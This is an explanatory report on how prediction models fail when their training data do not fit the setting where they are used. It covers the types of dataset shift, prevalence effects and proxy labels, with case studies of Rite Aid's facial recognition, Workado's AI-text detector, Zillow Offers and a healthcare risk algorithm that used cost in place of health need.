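# Do AI safety and assurance methods catch data that does not fit its use? Evidence from medical and commercial decision systems

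## What it means for data to apply where a system is used

Prediction models are computer programs that estimate something unknown about a person or an object from facts already on record. Hospitals use them to predict which patients will fall seriously ill, lenders to predict who will repay, insurers to identify members who need extra care, and shops to forecast sales. Developers build a model from past cases and measure its accuracy on other past cases. Everyone who later uses the model relies on the inference that it will be as accurate on new cases as it was on those. Assurance means gathering and checking evidence that a system is fit for a stated use, and much of that work is establishing whether this inference is sound.

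### A rule learned from a sample

Let X stand for the inputs to a model, such as a patient's age, temperature and blood results, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome in some population. Developers have only a sample from it. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the task as using pairs of X and Y to estimate P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. The finished model is a fixed rule that estimates this probability for any X, and a threshold determines whether that estimate triggers an action such as an alert.

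Before release, developers usually hold back part of the sample and score the rule on it, which is called internal validation. In external validation, testers use data from a place or period that did not supply the training data. An internal score reflects the population and recording habits behind one sample, so it does not guarantee similar accuracy at a hospital with other patients, machines or staff. Measuring accuracy where the rule is used would settle the matter, but this check is often missing. Castro and colleagues point out that the data a model receives after deployment come without true answers, which makes its accuracy hard or impossible to assess.

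*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) formally defines a model as failing to generalise when the probabilities it outputs for a new population differ from the true P(Y|X) there by more than sampling variation would explain. This definition covers both models that were never accurate in any population and models that were accurate until they were applied to a new one.

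### Wrong data, and right data in the wrong place

Provenance is the record of where data came from, how people collected and labelled them, and what anyone has done to them since. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a web standard for writing such records, describes them as a way to judge the quality, reliability or trustworthiness of data. A provenance failure occurs when data are not what their users believe them to be.

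Suppose a clinic trains a model to find wrist fractures on X-rays. A clerk filled in the "fracture" column of the data from the plaster-room log, so it records who went home in a cast, but the developers think it records a radiologist's findings. Bad sprains that were put in a cast are labelled as fractures, and hairline breaks that got only a splint are labelled as healthy wrists. The model therefore learns to predict who was given a cast, and its test score looks excellent because the test answers come from the same column.

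A transfer failure can happen without such a mistake. Suppose a lender builds a model on five years of car loans made in its branches to people with salaries. The outcome column correctly shows who repaid and who did not. Then the lender opens a website, self-employed people start to apply, and staff score them with the same model and cut-off. The lender has now relied on a result outside the deployment context in which it held, meaning the people, equipment, period, workflow and decision that a system serves.

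The two failures call for different checks. The clinic could retest its model on next year's records and still miss the problem, since the same clerk would have filled them in. It needs someone to ask what the column means. The lender needs to know how the new applicants repay. But a record of the data's provenance also matters for problems like the lender's, as an example from Castro and colleagues shows. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels leaves out the ones that looked harmless. A developer who knows this can foresee trouble if a clinic uses the model to screen every mole, but would otherwise have no particular reason to look for it.

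### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the data used to develop a system and that of the data it receives in use. The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y can be factored as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y), and the standard types of shift are defined by which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. A hospital begins to admit older patients, but a patient with any given set of inputs carries the same risk as before.
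- **Prevalence shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. More patients have influenza in winter, and influenza looks as it did in summer. Many papers call this prior shift or label shift.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs come to imply a different outcome. A new drug halves the deaths among patients whose records look just like those of earlier patients.

By Bayes' rule, a change in prevalence also changes P(Y|X), so the third definition on its own would include the second. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by using "concept shift" only when P(X|Y) changes too.

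The repair a model needs depends on the type of shift. Castro and colleagues note that under a pure covariate shift, a correct rule stays correct for the kinds of patient covered by the training data, but there is no guarantee for other kinds. A prevalence shift makes the model's probabilities wrong, but anyone with a good estimate of the new rate can calculate the error and correct it without collecting new labelled cases. Wan and colleagues warn, however, that a good estimate is hard to get in clinical practice. After a concept shift, someone has to learn the relationship again from new cases, because no similar calculation will correct the model. They may first have to notice that the relationship has changed, which may not be apparent from the recorded data.

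Concept shifts occur in medical practice. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which might have been labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Concept shifts can also exist between two cancer centres at the same time. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists among the causes different standards of care and unrecorded factors, such as genetic changes in a tumour.

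In practice the types occur together, and one can mask another. In a sleep research case described by Wan and colleagues, a group picked from the general population matched sleep-clinic patients on the measured characteristics, but prediction did not work equally well in both groups. Not all of a doctor's reasons for referring someone to a sleep clinic are recorded, so the same measurements implied different things in the two groups.

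In *dashi*, which describes software for measuring shifts, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent failures" for the resulting danger that a system keeps issuing predictions, with no warning, when its assumptions no longer hold.

### When the outcome itself is the wrong quantity

So far Y has stood for the quantity users care about. Often, though, Y is a proxy label, a different quantity recorded in its place. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y\* for what the decision-maker wants to know and Y for what the database holds. Its pairs include medical need (Y\*) and the cost of care (Y), creditworthiness and loan default, and job performance and a supervisor's reviews.

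A bad proxy can do harm without any dataset shift. P(X,Y) may be identical in training and in use, and the system may pass every accuracy test, because the tests compare predictions with Y. A second hospital's data will not expose the problem if that hospital also records costs. To find it, someone has to measure Y\* for at least some cases, or check whether cost tracks need in every group of patients. Developers often have nothing better than a proxy, so using one is not in itself a provenance failure, but it becomes one when users mistake Y for Y\*.

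Past decisions also determine which outcomes enter the database. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Guerdan and colleagues list this as a source of bias in outcome labels, along with measurement error.

### Measures of accuracy

For a yes-or-no outcome, sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. All three depend on the threshold the user sets.

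Calibration and AUROC assess the probabilities behind the alerts. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk should turn out to have the condition. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

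A model can have a high AUROC and still be terribly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women recruited after its development. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order, but a surgeon who followed the output would advise even a woman at extreme risk against the more extensive operation. The paper concludes that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

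### One model at two levels of prevalence

If a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is used on 1,000 patients on a specialist ward where a fifth have the condition, it flags 160 of the 200 patients who have it and 80 of the 800 who do not. Of these 240 alerts, 160 are correct, which is a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 67%.

Now move the model to a general clinic where 2% of patients have the condition. Among 1,000 patients it flags 16 of the 20 who have it and 98 of the 980 who do not. Only 16 of 114 alerts are correct, and the PPV is 14%. Nobody has changed the model, and its sensitivity and specificity are what they were. In general:

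PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a starker example, published by Germany's public health institute, on rapid COVID-19 tests. With 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the positive predictive value (PPV) was 81.6% when one person in ten had the infection and 2.0% when five in 10,000 did.

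It would be risky to leave this adjustment to the people who receive the alerts. Hefter and colleagues gave 86 people, 30 of them physicians, eight problems of this sort with all three numbers supplied. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. The sample was small and its physicians came from only two hospitals, but earlier, larger studies had similar results.

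Developers overlook prevalence too. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained models for 30 medical imaging tasks and then varied only the prevalence of each class in the test data. As prevalence moved away from that of the development data, calibration worsened and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer optimal. The accuracy of uncorrected models differed from the development result by up to 18 percentage points. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have seen no problem. An estimate of the new prevalence was enough to correct the models, but Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 published works using the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

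The worked example understates the problem in one respect, because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why they can also change between settings. Borderline cases are the easiest to get wrong, and their share varies between settings. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. A family doctor who applies those figures to patients of whom 10% have the infection would expect 78% of positive results to be correct. In a study of the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. With those figures, only 50% of positive results would be correct, so a doctor who corrected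 for prevalence alone would be far too confident in them.

There is some dispute over what causes such movements. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each under several kinds of bias. Estimated sensitivity and specificity tracked prevalence when the reference test, which supplied the "true" answers, made errors. They could also track it when some trait of the patients affected both their risk of disease and the accuracy of the test. A varied mix of patients did not produce the pattern by itself. So when a model's measured sensitivity falls at a new hospital, the cause may be errors in the reference answers or a difference in the patients, and the sensitivity figure alone is not enough to tell which.

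### Where a mismatch could come to light

Someone could catch a mismatch between the data and the use at four points: documentation, testing at another site, approval, and monitoring.

Documentation comes first, before anyone trains or buys a model. The first question in *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness of biomedical datasets* is whether a dataset's origin, context and purpose are defined. The paper cites one dataset on irregular heartbeats that has no information on any of these, and a chest X-ray collection, CheXpert, that fully describes them. Good documentation could expose the fracture column or the cost label, if whoever wrote it knew the truth about the data and the buyer reads it.

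Testing a model at another site can expose a transfer failure, at least for sites like the one tested. However, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, point out that a single score reflects both faults in the model and differences between the patients at the two sites. In Dutch data on a heart-valve procedure, they found that a model could score poorly overall but work as well for some groups as it had where it was developed, or score acceptably overall but work less well for some groups.

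At approval, a regulator or hospital committee compares the evidence with the intended use and can object if they do not fit. This check depends heavily on what the applicant submits. Monitoring starts once the system is running, and it is the only one of the four that deals with the actual people, equipment and period of use. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model in a new clinic without showing its output to clinicians, and then keep monitoring its accuracy and calibration. But the true outcomes needed for this may arrive late or never, and monitoring only the inputs can miss a concept shift.

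This report takes each kind of evidence separately because how failures get past these four points and how often they do so are different questions. An investigation of one failed system can trace the fault from the data to the harm, but it cannot show how common the fault is, because investigators hear only of failures that somebody noticed and reported. For example, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that the US regulator's database of adverse events involving medical devices has no way to report a covariate shift, since a change in the patients is not an adverse event. Auditors can go through hundreds of device files and count how many makers tested their product at a second site, but the count does not show whether or how a missing test led to a wrong decision about a patient.

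## Investigations of failed commercial systems

Companies seldom explain publicly why a system failed, so outsiders mostly learn the reasons from regulators, lawsuits and filings to investors. Such records exist for three US companies. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, allegedly used facial recognition on its customers without any evidence that it was accurate. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text using results from tests on a different kind of text. Zillow, a property website, had tested its house-price forecasts on past data, but such tests do not cover what happens when an estimate is used to make an offer to buy.

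All three companies settled, although a court still has to approve Zillow's settlement. The settlements limit what the cases can prove, because a complaint contains one side's allegations, probably with the worst examples first, and a settlement ends the case before a court decides which are true. Allegations are firmer when a regulator quotes a contract or counts entries in a company's own logs, because the company could easily point out a mistake. It is much harder to establish from one side's papers what caused a loss or what executives knew at the time.

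### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. According to its complaint (FTC, 2023), Rite Aid staff added photographs of suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest" to a watchlist, which grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras in the shops photographed customers, and software compared each face with the watchlist photographs. The software gave each match a confidence score and alerted staff on their phones if the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors. Staff had instructions to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

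Rite Aid had no figure for the accuracy of these alerts. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty as to "accuracy and reliability". The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not ask that vendor about testing, or get any test results from the second vendor when it switched. Rite Aid tried the system in a few stores before expanding, but did not measure how many of the pilot's alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

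Rite Aid knew its photographs were a problem. Its first vendor had warned that an enrolment without a good photograph "is not useful", and company policy required even lighting, a face pointed straight at the camera and no glasses. But staff used stills from security cameras, phone snapshots and even pictures of video monitors. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from Rite Aid's cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. The failure was therefore partly one of provenance. The software treated every enrolment as a usable picture of a face, and the people receiving the alerts generally did not see the confidence score that might have made them doubt a match.

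Even a good test result from the vendor would have needed careful interpretation, because false alerts increase with the number of people on a watchlist. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With 1,000 people enrolled, about one in 1,000 visitors who are not on the list sets off an alert. With 20,000 enrolled, about one in 50 does, so a store with 1,000 such visitors a day gets about 20 false alerts daily. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the images indefinitely. Even if someone had counted false alerts during the pilot, the count would therefore have been too low for the full rollout unless someone adjusted it for the larger watchlist.

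The customers in the chosen stores also differed from Rite Aid's customers in general. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The FTC notes that many facial recognition systems produce more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. Rite Aid's alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores. In one incident, staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

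#### Using time and place to find errors

The FTC needed only the enrolment that each face-matching alert referred to, the store and the time to show that many alerts were wrong. It did not have to establish who the people in front of the camera were, which is normally necessary to find out how often such a system is wrong.

Each enrolment is supposed to represent one person, who can be in only one place at a time. If two alerts for the same enrolment come from stores a distance *d* apart, separated by a time *t*, and *d/t* is faster than anyone could travel, at least one of the alerts is false. The FTC found over 2,000 alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 that were impossible or implausible in this way, given another alert for the same enrolment. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since one alert in a conflicting pair can be right, but an impossible pair is evidence of an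 error even when the customers' identities are unknown.

Two other patterns also suggested false alerts. Over 5,000 alerts in those months came from stores more than 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person. Shoplifters travel, so distance alone does not prove that a particular alert was false, but staff complained about the number of bad matches to distant enrolments. Stronger evidence came from a single enrolment that set off over 900 alerts in five days, at more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. One person could have made at most a small fraction of those visits.

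Sometimes employees had recorded a few outcomes that could be compared with the pattern of alerts. Staff in the Bronx enrolled a person's image on May 16, 2020, and by July that image had produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all alerts in the period. Over 99% of the image's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of its alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

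Rite Aid could have run this check itself, probably from the first weeks, with a short database query on records it or its vendors already held. But the check has a serious limitation. It would not catch the system mistaking a regular customer in Seattle for a suspect enrolled in Seattle, because the time and place of the match would look normal. Consistency checks like this can prove that errors exist, but they cannot measure the error rate, and a system that passes them may still be bad.

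Rite Aid needed to know the outcomes of alerts to calculate an error rate. Its second system let staff record outcomes, and company policy required them to, but they did not do so for about two thirds of alerts. The outcomes recorded for the remaining third would not have given a reliable rate. Staff may have been more likely to record some outcomes than others, and the FTC alleges that they had no training in comparing faces. Most enrolments did not include a name, so staff often could not ask customers whether they were the person on the list.

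Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal that Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. The company said they concerned a pilot that had ended more than three years earlier and involved a limited number of stores. The FTC puts the number of stores in the hundreds. The settlement does not resolve that disagreement or establish how many of the alerts were false overall.

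The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and sets conditions on any other automated biometric security system it might adopt. The FTC says the company must have solid proof of accuracy before it deploys such a system, and must shut it down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy adds that a monitoring programme must also be in place before deployment. The FTC advises other companies to test, assess and monitor these systems and make sure that their performance "in real-world settings" is up to standard. A vendor's score on well-lit portraits would be weak evidence of how a system performs in a shop that has blurred stills from a night-time camera.

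### Workado's AI-text detector

Unlike Rite Aid, which had no accuracy figure, Workado (formerly Content at Scale AI) widely advertised one for its AI-text detector. Customers, mainly marketers and other writers, could paste text into its website and see which sentences looked AI-generated. From September 2023 they could pay $49 a month for unlimited use. Workado claimed on the site that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it was trained on blog posts, essays, Wikipedia entries and more.

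According to the FTC's *Complaint*, which the agency first announced in April 2025, Workado had not built or trained the model. It used one that two students in Norway had made for a bachelor's thesis and put online for anyone to use. Sivesind and Winje, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, explain that they trained their academic detectors on 20,000 research abstracts. Half were by people and half by ChatGPT. The students tested this model on unseen abstracts and, as the FTC found, on non-academic text as well:

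| Measure | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.2% | 74.5% (best result) |
| Share of AI-written texts detected | 99.7% | 53.2% |

The 53.2% in the table is the model's sensitivity, and its overall accuracy was higher. The two are easy to confuse, especially since the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) refers to "around 53 percent accuracy" on non-academic text. The agency's complaint also compares the detector to a coin toss, which seems too harsh, because a coin would wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the sensitivity and accuracy figures for non-academic text came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones, and its main fault was missing AI text.

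Many of Workado's customers used AI to write marketing copy and wanted to know whether a search engine or a reader would notice. Workado's detector missed almost half of AI text, so it gave these customers false reassurance.

The students put the word "academic" in their model's name and headed their table of results "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Their model card, the documentation page published with a model, also describes the training data, so anyone at Workado who read it could have seen that the 98% figure was for research abstracts. Workado's advertising gave the figure without this limit. It also said the model had been trained on different data, so a customer who asked what the detector had been trained on would have received a reassuring but false answer. The students had also trained a detector on both abstracts and introductions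 to Wikipedia articles, which would have been closer to the description on Workado's website, but neither version was trained on marketing copy.

The AI-written abstracts also all came from ChatGPT, while Workado promised results for Claude, Bard and GPT-4 too. The students had trained the model on abstracts, but the product marked individual sentences. The FTC does not discuss this last difference, and the students' figures do not show how much it mattered.

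Workado could have exposed the problem by running its detector on 100 advertisements written by AI. A detector that caught 98% of them would miss about two, while one that caught 53% would miss about 47, a difference that is clear without statistical analysis. The company was well placed to find suitable examples because its business was helping people write marketing copy with AI. According to the FTC, it ran no test on the kind of text its customers submitted.

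Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC gave the order final approval in August 2025. Workado may no longer make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also requires it to keep any documents on why its test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases", including why their distribution is appropriate. This requirement comes close to the central question in every transfer failure, which is whether the data fit the use. If such a rule had applied to Workado in 2023, someone there might have had to explain in writing why research abstracts were a fair test for advertising copy. But the order binds only Workado, and documenting the reasoning does not ensure that it is sound.

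Readers can check much of the Workado case without relying on the FTC, because the students' model card is public and the complaint reproduces the advertisements. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at the company noticed the restriction to academic text and decided to ignore it. The students' tests also don't measure the detector's accuracy on the texts customers submitted, which could have been easier or harder to classify than the non-academic texts in the tests.

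### Zillow Offers

Anyone who compared Workado's training data with its product would have noticed the mistake. Zillow's mistake is harder to see because the company was valuing American houses both before and after.

Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began buying homes for cash, making light repairs and reselling them through a service called Zillow Offers. In February 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate would be its initial offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities. The company cited the Zestimate's median error of 1.9% for homes on the market as evidence that it was reliable. Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) reported that over 500,000 properties were eligible. After an owner accepted an offer, an inspector checked that Zillow's information about the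 home was correct.

The 1.9% figure did not quite fit this use. Owners who see an offer on Zillow's website often have not listed their homes for sale, and the Zestimate is much less accurate for unlisted homes. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to investors, gives a median error of 2.65% for listed homes and 7.26% for unlisted homes, probably because a listing supplies fresh photographs, a description and an asking price from someone who has been inside. For a $400,000 home, an error of 1.9% is $7,600 and one of 7.26% is about $29,000.

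The Zestimate estimates a home's value today, but Zillow also needed to know the price at which it could resell the home months later. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on the third-quarter earnings call (Zillow, 2021) that the plan had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had tested its forecasting with historical data and simulations. It aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even, in either direction.

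#### Sellers who know more than the model

Errors of several per cent need not ruin a company that buys thousands of homes, because overpayments and underpayments could cancel out, but they will not if owners can tell whether an offer is too high or too low.

A model that values 50 houses at $380,000 and another 50 at $420,000 has an average error of zero if every house is worth $400,000. If a company offers each owner the model's estimate, owners who know what their houses are worth will turn down $380,000 and accept $420,000. The company will then buy 50 houses and overpay by $20,000 on each.

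Economists call this adverse selection: the party with less information ends up with the deals that the better-informed party wanted to make. Let *e* be the model's error on a house, as a share of its value. A normal accuracy test measures *e* across all houses in the sample, but the buyer's average overpayment is E[*e* | owner accepts], the average error among houses whose owners said yes. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and owners know the exact value and accept any offer at or above it, this average is about 1.18 times the median absolute error. A median error of 1.9% then leads to an average overpayment of about 2.2%, and one of 7.26% to about 8.6%. Real owners know less about the value, and some accept a low offer for a quick sale. Zillow's inspections would also have removed part of the owners' advantage, since they could catch a wrong number of bedrooms, though probably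 not a noisy neighbour.

Adverse selection is a transfer failure because the company applies a result that held for houses in general to houses whose owners chose to accept its offer. It is also a concept shift that the company causes by using the model. If two houses look identical in the database, the one whose owner accepts the offer is likely to be worth less.

The problem is therefore hard to find by the usual methods. Historical sales don't record who would have accepted an offer from Zillow, so testing a model on them cannot reveal the problem. A silent trial, in which a company runs a model on live cases without acting on the output, would not help either, because owners cannot react to an offer they never see. The company has to make real offers and track what happens, including to the homes it fails to buy. If those homes regularly sell for more than Zillow offered, while the homes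 it buys resell for less than it paid, owners are selecting against Zillow. By 2021, Zillow had three years of offers that it could check for this pattern.

There is little evidence on whether sellers were more likely to accept Zillow's more generous offers. Barton told investors that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to Zillow, which leaves plenty of room for such selection. He presented the figure as a customer satisfaction problem, since the other 90% went away disappointed, and did not discuss whether the 10% had received the most generous offers.

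#### Explanations for the losses

On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more in the third quarter than it now expected to get back, and it expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, so the write-down came to about $31,000 for each home bought. Because Zillow was buying many more homes than it sold, it was committing money much faster than it was learning whether earlier purchases had been sound.

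Barton blamed unpredictable prices. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said (quoted in Inman, 2021). Zillow had made 5.76% per home in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth, a swing of 11 to 13 percentage points in a business meant to keep that figure within two points of zero. Its finance chief added that the forecasts had failed to keep up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of the year, and that the rise had then slowed sharply. Zillow had tested its forecasts on a period that contained nothing like the pandemic housing market, so on this account the failure was an ordinary dataset shift.

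Shareholders who sued Zillow give a different account. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarises their allegations about Project Ketchup, an internal programme that Zillow launched to catch up with rival home-buyers. Zillow had originally set its offers using an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts. Under Project Ketchup, it allegedly added systematic increases, called "overlays", to the price. A case summary by the legal research service Midpage puts the alleged increases at 4 to 8 percentage points. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the plaintiffs say that the algorithm had underestimated price growth, so Zillow's offers were too low to attract enough sellers. They say the company then raised its offers while telling the public that the algorithm had improved.

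If Zillow was paying the algorithm's estimate plus a premium, the published error rates did not apply to its offers, because those rates described only the estimate. On a $400,000 home, the premium would have been between $16,000 and $32,000. A model's validation results do not cover prices that managers have raised to meet a purchasing target.

Both sides in the lawsuit agree that the forecasts were too low in early 2021 and that Zillow wanted to buy more homes. They disagree over whether the later losses came from a forecasting failure or from a decision to pay more than the forecasts justified. Adverse selection could have added to the losses in either case, but it does not explain the whole pattern, because on its own it would also have reduced profits in the second quarter, when Zillow did unusually well. Those profits were probably high because prices rose so quickly between purchase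 and resale, and a rise like that can hide the cost of buying the wrong homes.

*Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America review of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and put up for sale, which found vast overpayments in some cities. Bad local forecasts, generous overlays and well-informed sellers could each have produced that result, so this outside evidence does not identify the cause. The size of the losses is also uncertain. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster than expected and with better results per home than it had projected. The forecasts behind the write-down had apparently been too pessimistic, which fits Barton's complaint that prices were hard to predict in both directions.

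The lawsuit might have produced an answer. Zillow's files should contain the algorithm's estimate for each home, the company's offer and the owner's reply. Sale records would show what many homes eventually sold for, including ones Zillow did not buy. A large gap between the estimates and the offers would point to the overlays. If the estimates were equally wrong for homes Zillow bought and homes it did not, forecasting would be the better explanation. Larger overestimates among the homes it bought would point to selection. On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's attempt to stop the class action (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). About three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end it (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the deal, there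 will be no trial, and the two sides will not have to present those records to a jury.

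## Studies that traced what the training data measured

Medical researchers have sometimes had the access to records that outsiders lack in Zillow's case, so they could compare what a model's training data recorded with what its users thought the data meant. They have done this for software that picks patients for extra care and for models that detect COVID-19 on chest scans. Much less is public about the training of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments.

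### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients by how much care they are likely to need. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital.

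The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict total medical spending.

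The researchers linked the scores to medical records from the following year. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure. These measurements are a useful check because diagnosis counts depend partly on how often patients see a doctor. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may have missed more of their illnesses and understated the gap.

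The gap arose because annual spending on care was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending accurately will give Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

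#### Why an ordinary accuracy test would have passed the model

A developer who tests the model against its own label checks whether patients with a given risk score go on to have the predicted costs over the next year. A careful developer also checks this separately for each race. The model did well on both checks. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The bias appears only when someone compares the average illness of Black and white patients with the same score over that year.

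Measuring illness would not have been enough without that comparison. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the label, and looked at the 3% of patients to whom each gave the highest scores:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
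| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients who were much sicker and more expensive than average, so a hospital that looked only at overall results might have accepted any of them. But using illness instead of cost as the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected.

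The researchers also simulated a correction by repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures how biased the scores were, but hospitals should not expect to reach 46.5% by changing the label, because the simulation used illnesses from the same year that the score was meant to predict and never moved a sick white patient up from below the threshold. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to the share a retrained model would select.

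Doctors saw further information on each patient before deciding whom to enrol, but they corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

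Better documentation might not have prevented this failure, because the use of cost was openly known. A Society of Actuaries review had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. A buyer could have known about both the use of cost and the unequal spending without connecting them.

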